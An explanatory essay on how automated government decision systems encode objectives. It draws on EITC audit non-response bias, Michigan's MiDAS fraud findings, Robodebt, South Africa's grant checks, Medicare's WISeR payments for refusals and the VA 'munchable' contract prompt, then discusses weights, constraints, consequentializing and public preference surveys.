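Under the formula's version of the instrumental view, she has no grounds for complaint. The chance of error is zero, so no safeguard can lower it enough to justify even a small cost. Most people will feel that she is still owed something. Part of what she lacks is practical. She can't tell whether the cause was a new job, a missing form or a child's eighteenth birthday, so she can't plan or try to qualify again. She also can't argue that the rule itself is unjust or unlawful, because she doesn't know which rule it was. A measure of error doesn't capture these losses, though a broader instrumental view could.

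If the oracle also explains that her earnings passed the legal limit in March, much of the objection no longer applies, even though she still gets no hearing. Nothing she could say would change the result, and a hearing with a fixed result may be more insulting than none. The example therefore suggests that even a perfectly accurate agency owes people reasons, but it gives weaker support for hearings. A defender of the dignitary view could answer that officials should have to face the people they harm, but it is harder to say what the woman gains from this if she has understood and accepted the reason.

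American law recognises the denial of a hearing as a wrong in itself, but awards little money for it. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court held that students whose schools had suspended them without a hearing could recover one dollar, even if the suspensions were justified.

Cost is the main practical objection to the dignitary view. The Court noted in Eldridge's case that, because a welfare budget is limited, money spent on protecting people who will probably lose may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". This objection is much stronger against long oral hearings than against giving reasons, which an automated system can print in every letter for almost nothing if its designers know why it reached its result.

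No agency has an oracle, and two features of the story are harder to imitate than the oracle's accuracy. First, we know the oracle is faultless only because that is a premise of the story, whereas a real agency finds many of its mistakes when people see its reasons and reply. Second, the story assumes that every case has one correct answer. Under American disability law, officials must decide whether someone could do any other "substantial gainful work" given their age, education and experience, and two careful officials can disagree about that even with all the facts.

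### When silence counts as noncompliance

American tax credit audits by mail show how a poor procedure can also make the data less reliable. The claimant has to prove the claim, for example with a birth certificate and school records. If nobody replies, the IRS sends more letters, and after about six months it refuses the whole credit. If the letters can't be delivered, the IRS tries to find a current address, and it refuses the credit if they still can't be delivered.

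According to a study that Black and colleagues cite, up to 75 percent of these audits ended in a finding of noncompliance because of non-response, undeliverable mail or an insufficient reply. One version of the study, by Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2018) in *Tax Enforcement and Tax Policy*, covered returns for 2010 to 2012. Among self-employed claimants, about 15 percent of audits ended with undelivered mail and 50 percent with no response. Among wage earners, the shares were about 10 and 40 percent. The IRS refused the credit in 95 percent of audits of self-employed claimants and 90 percent of audits of wage earners.

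The 75 percent figure matches a later version with more years of data. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, reported these results for about 1.27 million audits:

| How the audit ended | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, mail undelivered | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Refused, no response | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| Refused after a reply, claimant neither agreed nor objected | 21.7% | 20.6% |
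| Refused, claimant agreed | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Allowed in full | 6.2% | 7.3% |

The first three rows add up to 80 percent of all audits for the self-employed and 77 percent for wage earners, which the text of the study rounds to "roughly 75 percent". They make up about 85 percent of the audits in which the IRS refused the credit. In the third row, the claimants did reply, but the IRS found their documents insufficient. The first two rows, in which claimants didn't reply or the mail wasn't delivered, account for about 57 percent of all audits and just over 60 percent of refusals.

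These figures don't show that the claimants who didn't answer were eligible. The IRS had flagged their returns as suspicious, and someone who knows that a claim is false has little reason to answer. Others may not have understood the letter or had the documents. Guyton and colleagues conclude that the IRS can't tell these groups apart, and that the number of eligible people among them is unknown.

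People's behavior after the audits suggests that the number isn't zero. In the year after an audit, audited people were about 30 percentage points less likely to claim the credit than similar people whom the IRS had flagged but not audited. Some may have learned that they didn't qualify. But Guyton and colleagues found in an earlier version of their paper that audited people also became more likely to receive an IRS letter saying that they appeared to qualify for the credit but hadn't claimed it.

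If an agency trains a model on such results, silence becomes part of the label. Let q be the share of people in a group who are really ineligible and r the share who reply. Assume for simplicity that eligible and ineligible people are equally likely to reply, and that the agency judges every reply correctly. Then:

recorded noncompliance = (1 − r) + r × q

Suppose that 40 percent of people in each of two groups are ineligible, and that anyone who doesn't reply is recorded as ineligible. In the first group, 80 percent reply, so the recorded rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52 percent. In the second, where people move house more often, only 40 percent reply, and the recorded rate is 76 percent. A model would learn that the second group is much riskier. This is label choice bias caused by the procedure. In practice, ineligible claimants probably reply less often than eligible ones, which would change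 the figures.

The formula also shows why a recovery target can reward bad procedure. If a more confusing letter lowers r, recorded noncompliance rises, and so do the agency's apparent savings. The agency also spends less time per case because it has fewer replies to read.

It isn't clear how much the IRS's confidential scores depend on such results. The random audits that researchers used to compare targets are less prone to this problem. Guyton and colleagues explain that in these audits, an auditor often speaks to the taxpayer, sometimes repeatedly, and the two work out the correct tax together.

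### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated a claimant's failure to respond as evidence of fraud. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with those of employers. Where the two differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case.

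Some of the mismatches came from the system's own arithmetic, which could spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned about $460 a week while unemployed.

People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency collected the money from their wages and tax refunds, which was how many of them first learned of the accusation.

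The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, 85 percent were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong, so staff involvement helped but didn't make the process reliable. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have received too much money by mistake.

The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages if it violated their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

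These numbers are enough to condemn the system on the instrumental view. The two views differ on the remaining 15 percent of the computer's findings, about 6,000 cases in which the review upheld the accusation. People in those cases who had never seen the accusation were deprived of notice just as much as the innocent people were, but a count of errors leaves them out.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake with annual incomes. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefit rules based each payment on what a person earned that fortnight, but the scheme took the person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

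Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Their annual income is $13,000, or $500 a fortnight on average. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the scheme calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight and a total debt of $2,600, even though the person owes nothing.

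Officials had previously asked employers for payslips in many such cases. Under Robodebt, the person had to find the evidence, sometimes for a job they had left years earlier. This saved the government the cost of investigating. If the person didn't provide evidence, the government used the average to calculate the debt, so the amount depended partly on whether they replied.

In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia declared, with the government's consent, that a debt based on averaging was not valid because officials had no evidence that could support it. In approving a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission,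 Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The Australian case involves legality as well as due process. Some of the people accused under the scheme had probably been overpaid, and an averaged debt could be close to the right amount. Such a debt was still unlawful, because the state had no proper basis for demanding it. If the target had been dollars recovered, all A$751 million would have counted as a success until the government repaid it.

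MiDAS's fraud findings and Robodebt's debts came from fixed rules that people wrote to find and recover overpayments, not from models trained to predict an outcome. They are therefore evidence about what can happen when an agency pursues recoveries with weak procedures, rather than about machine learning. But a model trained on such findings could repeat their errors. If an agency had used Michigan's 40,195 automatic findings as training examples of fraud, about 34,000 of the labels would have been false.

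### Rules that the public never debated

The seemingly technical step of averaging someone's income over a year changed what hundreds of thousands of people had to prove. Under American administrative law, agencies normally publish a proposed rule for public comment, and they give notice and a hearing to a person whose case they decide. The law professor Danielle Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems combine rulemaking with individual decisions and lose the safeguards of both. A programmer's choice works as a rule that the public had no chance to comment on, and a person who receives a poor explanation of a decision can't challenge it properly at a hearing.

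Public participation is another value that a target doesn't record. A model may predict incorrect claims equally well whether or not its designers consulted claimants. Consultation might have caught the averaging problem early, since anyone with seasonal work could have explained it. But people can also deserve to be consulted about rules that govern them even if they have no new information to offer.

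Publishing the rules doesn't guarantee that they are fair. South Africa's government set out its automated checks in formal regulations, and a court still rejected them. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes the case. In May 2020 the country introduced a grant for people with almost nothing to live on, now worth R370 a month, or about US$23. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. An automated system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. The April 2022 regulations allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the system's result as definitive.

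One criterion was whether an applicant had received any bank deposit, so a loan from a friend or money held for a relative could count as income. Rejected applicants could appeal only online, which was little use to those who had struggled to apply online.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rands. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new process. The totals alone can't show how many of the people who stopped receiving the grant still qualified, and anyone judging the system by money saved would have no reason to check.

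The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. Gaffley doesn't read the judgment as a ban on automated decisions. He says they are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring against constitutional requirements. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026.

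## Objectives set by contracts and prompts

South Africa's government wrote its automated checks into regulations, where campaigners and judges could read them. The rule that matters is often harder to find. A company may train its model on a sound target, but if an agency pays it more for one answer than another, the payment terms affect how the company uses the model. An agency may also skip training and give a general-purpose language model written instructions on what to look for. In both cases the *effective objective*, meaning the outcome that the arrangement as a whole favours in practice, is not in any training label, so an auditor who reads only the model's documentation will miss it.

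### A share of the spending avoided

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, doctors seldom need permission before they treat a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year test of a stricter system in six states. A different company in each state uses AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays it. Software alone may approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal.

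In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS set the policy goal of reducing wasteful and fraudulent care without any loss of quality. It cited an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and pointed out that paying doctors a fee for each service gives them a reason to provide too many.

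The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the calculation for each refused request that qualifies:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is usually the average amount Medicare paid for the treatment in that state over the previous 12 months. The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. If its regular contractors used to refuse 3 percent of claims for the treatment, the discount is 3 percent. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a company that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for one that earns 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for one that earns less. For a $4,000 treatment with a 3 percent discount, the company earns $970 for a refusal at the highest quality multiplier, $873 for a refusal at the lowest, and nothing for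 an approval.

A refusal stops qualifying for payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it, or if someone wins an appeal after Medicare rejects the claim. CMS takes back any payment it has already made for a refusal that is overturned on appeal.

These conditions leave gaps. If a company refuses a request because of a technical error in the paperwork and the doctor gives up, the refusal counts as money saved, even if the patient qualified for the treatment. The IRS similarly counted unanswered letters as noncompliance. A request made after the 120 days counts as new, so under the guide's rules a company that approves the treatment on day 130 can still be paid for refusing it earlier. Appealing is also risky, because the doctor must first provide the treatment and have Medicare reject the claim.

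Suppose a company receives 100 requests for the $4,000 treatment, and 70 of them meet Medicare's rules. If it decides every request correctly, it refuses 30 and earns $29,100. If it refuses all 100 and doctors get half of the 70 wrongful refusals reversed, 65 refusals stand, and the company earns $56,745 even at the lowest quality score.

No company could refuse everything for long, because CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or end the agreement. The incentive matters more for borderline requests. A company that falls from the highest quality score to the lowest loses 10 percent of its payments, so it still earns more if its lasting refusals rise by more than about 11 percent, ignoring the cost of extra reviews.

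The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that CMS pays Medicare's regular contractors according to what their reviews cost. These contractors apply the same coverage rules as the WISeR companies. A company could use the same model, with the same label and accuracy, under either contract, but only the WISeR contract gives it a reason to refuse more requests. That contract resembles the arrangement in *Tumey v. Ohio*, where a mayor earned a fee only for convictions, although a WISeR company can lose its fee on appeal.

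### CMS's defence

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the terms discourage wrongful refusals. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company receives at most one payment, however many times it refuses, and bears the cost of every review. CMS also says it hasn't changed what Medicare covers.

These rules do make a wrongful refusal more expensive for the company. In the example, suppose that each of the 70 wrongful refusals and 35 successful resubmissions took $100 of a clinician's time. The company would spend an extra $10,500 and still be well ahead. It would lose money by refusing too often only if reviews cost much more or doctors overturned many more refusals.

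The quality adjustment, which CMS says reflects accuracy and timeliness, changes a company's pay by at most 10 percent. A patient's pain while waiting affects pay only indirectly, through the timeliness measure. CMS also planned to monitor clinical outcomes, possibly including hospital admissions and deaths, and may add more measures to the payment formula later.

The agency's case for reviewing these treatments is stronger than its case for paying reviewers this way. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700 percent in two years, and a government inspector warned of possible fraud, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. CMS also cites an earlier test of prior authorization for ambulance rides, which found no harm to patients' care. But CMS calls WISeR's payment method novel, so that test provides little evidence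 about what happens when reviewers earn a share of the savings. Prior authorization also doesn't directly change prices, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes the growth in spending on skin substitutes largely to price increases.

### What happened in 2026

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records in March 2026. It argues that the payment terms reward companies for denying care and that a penalty of 5 to 10 percent is too weak a safeguard. The records it obtained show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS chose these treatments because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could reflect unnecessary requests, bad paperwork or excessive strictness, and the totals don't distinguish between these causes.

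Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. It asked Virtix to explain "denial patterns that raise questions." It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed a late start and technical problems for its failure to send any decision letters.

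Delay is weaker evidence of a motive to refuse, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, which would have earned it nothing. A rushed start probably explains much of the early trouble. But patients suffered from the delays. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. In records that EFF released, Ohio doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. Neither source shows how many patients lost care they were entitled to.

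In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off WISeR's funding, but that bill stalled. The program continued under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11, 2026.

### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all its contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, built a tool to help choose which contracts to cancel. He had no experience in health care or government. He told ProPublica that he finished the first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

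Lavingia didn't train a model on past cancellations, so the tool had no target variable. It sent the text of each contract to an existing language model, along with a *prompt*, a set of written instructions. ProPublica obtained the prompts, and Lavingia later published them in full. In them, he told the model to label a contract "munchable" if the VA could do without it, and to spare computer systems "directly supporting patient care". Munchable contracts included diversity programmes and any work that the VA's own employees could easily do. He also told the model to sort contracts by their distance from the patient, keeping bedside nurses and marking work several steps removed from care as munchable.

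The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. It had no information about the hospital that used the service or about who would do the work if the contract ended.

ProPublica found two kinds of errors, one of which came from misreading contracts. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A better model that read the whole document would probably get most of those figures right.

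Other errors came from the instructions. The tool marked a contract for internet service as "munchable." A hospital can't run without the internet, but internet service doesn't directly provide patient care, so a model that applied the "directly supporting" test literally could read the contract correctly and still recommend cancelling it. The test left out how much other work depends on a service. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that "there's a lot of dominoes that go with canceling just one contract."

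Under the prompts, work also counted as dispensable if VA employees could do it, whether or not the VA had enough staff. ProPublica reported that officials were aiming at the time to cut about 80,000 of the VA's nearly 500,000 staff, and that the department had not explained how it would take on more work with fewer people.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. That doesn't prove the tool caused the cancellations. The VA said its staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any, and its press secretary called the review a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia conceded to ProPublica that "mistakes were made", and said nobody should simply run his code and follow its recommendations. ProPublica reported that two senators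 had asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

### Where the objective is written and who can change it

An auditor can look up the definition of the label a model was trained on and check it against that column of the training data. Changing the label means relabeling old cases and retraining the model, which takes time and usually leaves a record.

WISeR's objective is set in CMS's agreements with the companies, and the guide explains how their payment is calculated. A company's technical documents could truthfully state that its software predicts whether a request meets Medicare's rules, yet never mention that the company earns money only from refusals. CMS can also change the payment terms without any change to the software. It reissued the guide on December 23, 2025, nine days before the launch, because it had amended the payment method. Critics can therefore end up using different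 figures. When EFF announced its lawsuit, it put the companies' share of savings at up to 20 percent, whereas CMS's May 2026 guide gives 25 percent.

GAO ruled in May 2026 that the notice launching WISeR was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The health department replied that the notice was only guidance.

Six months before WISeR began, CMS announced in its 2025 request for applications that it would pay for refusals. It called the quality adjustment "critical" for "minimizing any adverse incentives", so it had considered the danger, and the omission was not careless in Laufer and colleagues' sense. But its description of the payment design gave neither the companies' percentage nor the size of the quality penalty, so outsiders could not judge whether the penalty was large enough. The public got the signed agreements only because EFF sued.

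The VA tool's objective was written inside its code in a few paragraphs of ordinary English that one engineer could rewrite in minutes. A hospital administrator who read them before the tool ran would not have needed any knowledge of machine learning to ask what would happen to the internet service. The public could not read the prompts until after the VA had used the tool.

Reading a prompt still doesn't reveal the whole rule, because the model has to interpret words like "directly". A more capable model might spare the internet contract because hospitals need a connection. That would be a better answer, but it would rest on a judgment that no official had written down or approved. Another model could interpret the word differently, so replacing the model can change the objective even if nobody edits the prompt. An auditor therefore needs a record of which model the agency used, the exact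 instructions, and the text the model received. An impact assessment form that covers only training data would miss all of these, along with how the agency pays its vendor.

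## Whether left-out values can be put into the objective

When an auditor finds that a label, contract or prompt leaves out an important value, the agency can add it to the objective with a weight, impose it as a constraint, protect it through a separate procedure, or stop optimising and make the decision some other way.

Suppose a school district has 100 places on a mentoring programme for teenagers who may drop out. East School and West School each have 100 students who qualify. Analysts estimate how much a mentor would raise each student's chance of graduating, and the objective is to produce as many extra graduates as possible. Mentoring does less at West, where students have long bus journeys and miss sessions, so the model gives every place to East. The school board also wanted to help both schools and to hear from families before deciding what their children need, but the objective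 includes neither aim.

### Giving the value a weight

The district could subtract a penalty for unequal treatment:

score = extra graduates − λ × (difference between the schools' places)

The weight, λ, is the number of graduates the board would give up to narrow the difference by one place. The table compares three ways to divide the places, assuming each school's places go to the students who would gain most.

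| East places | West places | Extra graduates | Score if λ = 0.01 | Score if λ = 0.05 | Score if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 36 | 35 | 31 | 16 |
| 75 | 25 | 35 | 34.5 | 32.5 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With the smallest weight, East still gets every place. With the middle one, West gets 25 places, and with the largest, the schools share the places equally. The board doesn't need to know its weight exactly, since any weight between 0.02 and 0.1 gives West 25 places.

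A weight also sets the rate at which the value can be traded for other things. As Laufer and colleagues explain, an objective makes any two decisions comparable by their total utility. A large enough gain in one thing can therefore make up for a loss in another. Suppose East starts an evening club that needs all 100 of its students and would raise the first option from 36 extra graduates to 39. If λ is 0.05, that option now scores 34 and beats 32.5, so West loses all its places even though nobody decided that it matters less. Including West used to mean one fewer graduate and now means four fewer. A board that sees fairness as one good among several should accept this result, but a board that had promised West some help should not.

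Before choosing a weight, the district should check that the trade-off is real. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that an apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy depends on the outcome analysts choose to predict. If West's records count students who move to another school as dropouts, mentoring there may look less useful than it is, and correcting the label could shrink the conflict. But if long bus journeys really do make mentoring less effective, a trade-off will remain even with better records.

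### Setting a minimum

The district could instead require at least 25 places for each school. This gives the same result as the middle weight, with 35 extra graduates. But when the evening club opens, West keeps its 25 places and the district forgoes four graduates.

But West will never get a 26th place. Laufer and colleagues explain that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another. Only the objective ranks them, and the top-ranked option tends to lie right at the limit. In their example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats builds the minimum number. In the district, each place moved from East to West reduces the number of graduates, so West would get exactly 10 places if the minimum were 10. The rule that IRS audit rates must never fall as income rises had a similar effect on audits of higher earners.

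It therefore matters which goal is the objective and which is the constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare a private bus company that maximises profit while meeting a minimum level of access with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. The district could maximise West's places, up to an equal share, while requiring at least 34 extra graduates. If benefits change evenly between the table's rows, West would get 30 places, and the number of extra graduates would now be at its minimum of 34.

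A minimum works well when people are entitled to a definite amount of something. It works less well when more would always be better. It also ignores losses elsewhere, so West would keep its 25 places even if the district had 20 fewer graduates as a result. The board can also combine a minimum with a weight. With a minimum of 25 and a weight of 0.2, the schools share the places equally, and West still has its minimum if circumstances change.

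### Protecting the value through a separate procedure

Neither method ensures that anyone listens to the families. The district could add the number of family meetings to the objective, but staff could then raise the score by holding short meetings with the families who are easiest to reach.

The alternative is to leave the objective unchanged and add duties for the people who use the model. Before confirming a place, a counsellor explains why the district chose the student and asks what the family thinks. A family whose child didn't get a place can ask someone else to review the decision. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a student who is very likely to leave school because they plan to move to another city. A model that predicts dropout could rank this student near the top, although a mentor would do little to keep them enrolled. The counsellor's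 conversation with the family would reveal the planned move.

If the district holds back 10 places for successful reviews, it gives up about 3.5 extra graduates at the average rate, minus however many graduate because of those reviews. It also needs time for at least 100 meetings. The procedure changes decisions only if counsellors have the authority to depart from the ranking. Michigan's fraud findings showed that human involvement alone does not guarantee correct decisions.

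### Whether every duty can be rewritten as an outcome

Some philosophers would say that a duty to hear families can go into an objective like any other value. They call this *consequentializing*, which means rewriting a moral theory about duties as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. James Dreier described the method in a 1993 paper, quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011): "take the features of an action that the theory considers to be relevant" and build them into the consequences. For example, if breaking promises is wrong, an outcome that includes a broken promise is worse for that reason.

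An outcome here means everything that would be true if someone acted, not only the later effects. The fact that the district decided without hearing the family can therefore make an outcome worse.

The classic objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which argues that rights are *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, and not goals to promote. Suppose a counsellor could skip one family's meeting and use the time to stop a neighbouring office from skipping two. If the objective were to minimise skipped meetings, the counsellor should skip the meeting, because the total would fall from two to one. On Nozick's view, the counsellor still owes the first family a meeting.

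Douglas Portmore and other defenders of consequentializing reply that the ranking can differ from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with Abe, who could break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A bystander might prefer one broken promise to two, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should give a higher rank to the outcome in which he keeps his word. The counsellor could similarly give priority to the meetings they personally owe.

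Brown argues that some moral theories still can't be rewritten, because they violate one of three conditions. The first is agent neutrality, which requires the same ranking for everyone, so Portmore's reply abandons it. The second is that there are no moral dilemmas. If the board believed it would be wrong to refuse either of two students the last place, no ranking could represent that belief, because a ranking always puts at least one option at the top. The third, which Brown calls dominance, concerns the consistency between choices that any single ranking requires. Hurley goes further and argues that standard theories such as Kant's and Aristotle's can't be rewritten either.

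Even where rewriting works, it may not help anyone design a system. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, point out that one can describe anything as maximising a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. Writing that function requires already knowing the answer, so it is useless for making a decision. Philosophers who consequentialize a theory start with its verdicts and look for a ranking that matches them, but the district needs the ranking to find out what to do.

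Uncertainty creates a further problem for absolute duties. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes representing an absolute ban on lying by giving one's own lies infinite disvalue. Suppose the district gave infinite disvalue to deciding without hearing a family. Any letter might get lost, so every way of allocating places would have an expected score of minus infinity, and the system couldn't choose between them. Dreier's version puts an absolute duty ahead of everything else and uses other goals only to break ties. The district would then have to spend its mentoring budget on cutting lost letters from two in a thousand to one in a thousand before it could consider graduation numbers. A finite weight avoids both results, but then enough extra graduates would justify skipping a hearing, which Nozick denied.

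A rule about the district's own conduct, such as "send the letter, telephone if nobody replies, and wait ten days," is easier to follow. Staff can comply with it fully even though some letters will get lost. An agency will therefore usually do better to write a duty like this as a rule, even if consequentializers are right that an objective can represent most duties in principle.

### When neither option is better

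Even for outcomes, the right weight may not exist. Suppose the board compares the 75–25 split, with 35 extra graduates, to the equal split, with 30, and its members think neither is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, one more graduate would make the 75–25 split better. But the members may still think neither is better when the figure rises to 36.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of *incommensurability*, where neither option is better, they aren't equal, and a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argued that such options can still be compared. She described them as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

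A single weight can't represent either view. Once λ has a value, each option has a score, and either one score is higher or the two are equal. If λ is 0.1, the two options tie at 30, and one more graduate breaks the tie.

People can know all the relevant facts about two options and remain torn, and setting a weight then looks more like making a decision than discovering something. Sometimes, though, a board is simply unsure and would find the right weight if it thought for longer, so it should look for facts it has missed, such as how West's students fare without mentors.

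Some weights are still more reasonable than others. Suppose the members agree only that λ should be between 0.05 and 0.15. Giving all the places to East is never the best option in that range. The 75–25 split is best at the lower weights, and equal shares are best at the higher ones. An analyst can report this honestly by ruling out the all-East option and leaving elected members to choose between the other two. Picking 0.1 and presenting the result as optimal would hide that choice.

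### Asking the public

In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) try to set the weight using people's preferences. They studied how a public defender's office in Santa Clara County might give clients free rides to court. Buying the most court appearances per dollar favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. In a simulation based on the office's records, spending an $80,000 budget this way came to $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Like the district's formula, their objective subtracts a weighted penalty for such differences.

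They then surveyed a sample of 136 Americans that matched census figures for sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived farther from court on average and so cost more to transport. A graphic showed several ways of dividing the rides, including one that maximised appearances and one that gave each group half. Some respondents saw the options in ascending order and others in descending, to reduce the influence of whichever came first.

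The vast majority would accept fewer appearances to give Black clients more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave Black clients about half the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give Black clients more than half.

The penalty formula doesn't fit people who chose to give Black clients more than half of the rides. Beyond an equal split, each further ride for a Black client reduces appearances and widens the difference between the groups, so no positive weight on that difference would produce their choice. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that their method could use other targets for each group, but the agency would first have to decide that equality wasn't the aim. An average answer of one half also hides people's disagreement about that aim.

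The survey was small, its respondents had nothing at stake, and its results may not apply to mentoring. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), a larger survey experiment, people thought it fair to consider someone's upbringing when allocating affordable housing but not a COVID medication. Their answers also depended on who was allocating the resource. An agency could instead infer a weight from its own past decisions, but it might repeat the mistakes in those decisions.

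Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing policymakers pairs of outcomes and finding the weight that best matches their choices. The weight then summarises preferences people already have, so a survey can measure what the public prefers, but the board still has to decide whether to follow those preferences, particularly if most voters live near East School. The board should also look at the results a weight produces. In the simulations, one method that learned as it ran spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average with no penalty, and $2.21 less with a mild one.

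### The case against optimising

Wang and colleagues doubt that agencies should use such systems at all. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition wouldn't cover the IRS models, which estimate whether a return is already wrong. From 387 articles, reports and web pages, they found 47 possible examples and studied eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They raise seven objections:

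- *Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.* The student who plans to move away is one example.
- *The target differs from the real goal.* Depending on the school, Navigate, a tool for identifying students at risk of dropping out, predicts enrolment until the next autumn, graduation within four years or graduation at any time.
- *The training data don't match the place of use.* Some areas that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending in its training data, which leads to too much detention.
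- *Individual lives are hard to predict.* COMPAS had access to 137 features, but a simple model with two did almost as well.
- *Technical fixes can't remove all differences between groups.* If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated model can't generally give both the same rate of false alarms.
- *A real chance to contest decisions costs time and money.* This reduces the savings that developers promise, and none of the eight systems seemed to offer an adequate one.
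- *People adapt.* A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age, giving people less reason to look after them.

Wang and colleagues conclude in the draft that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before use. In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they say instead that the concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

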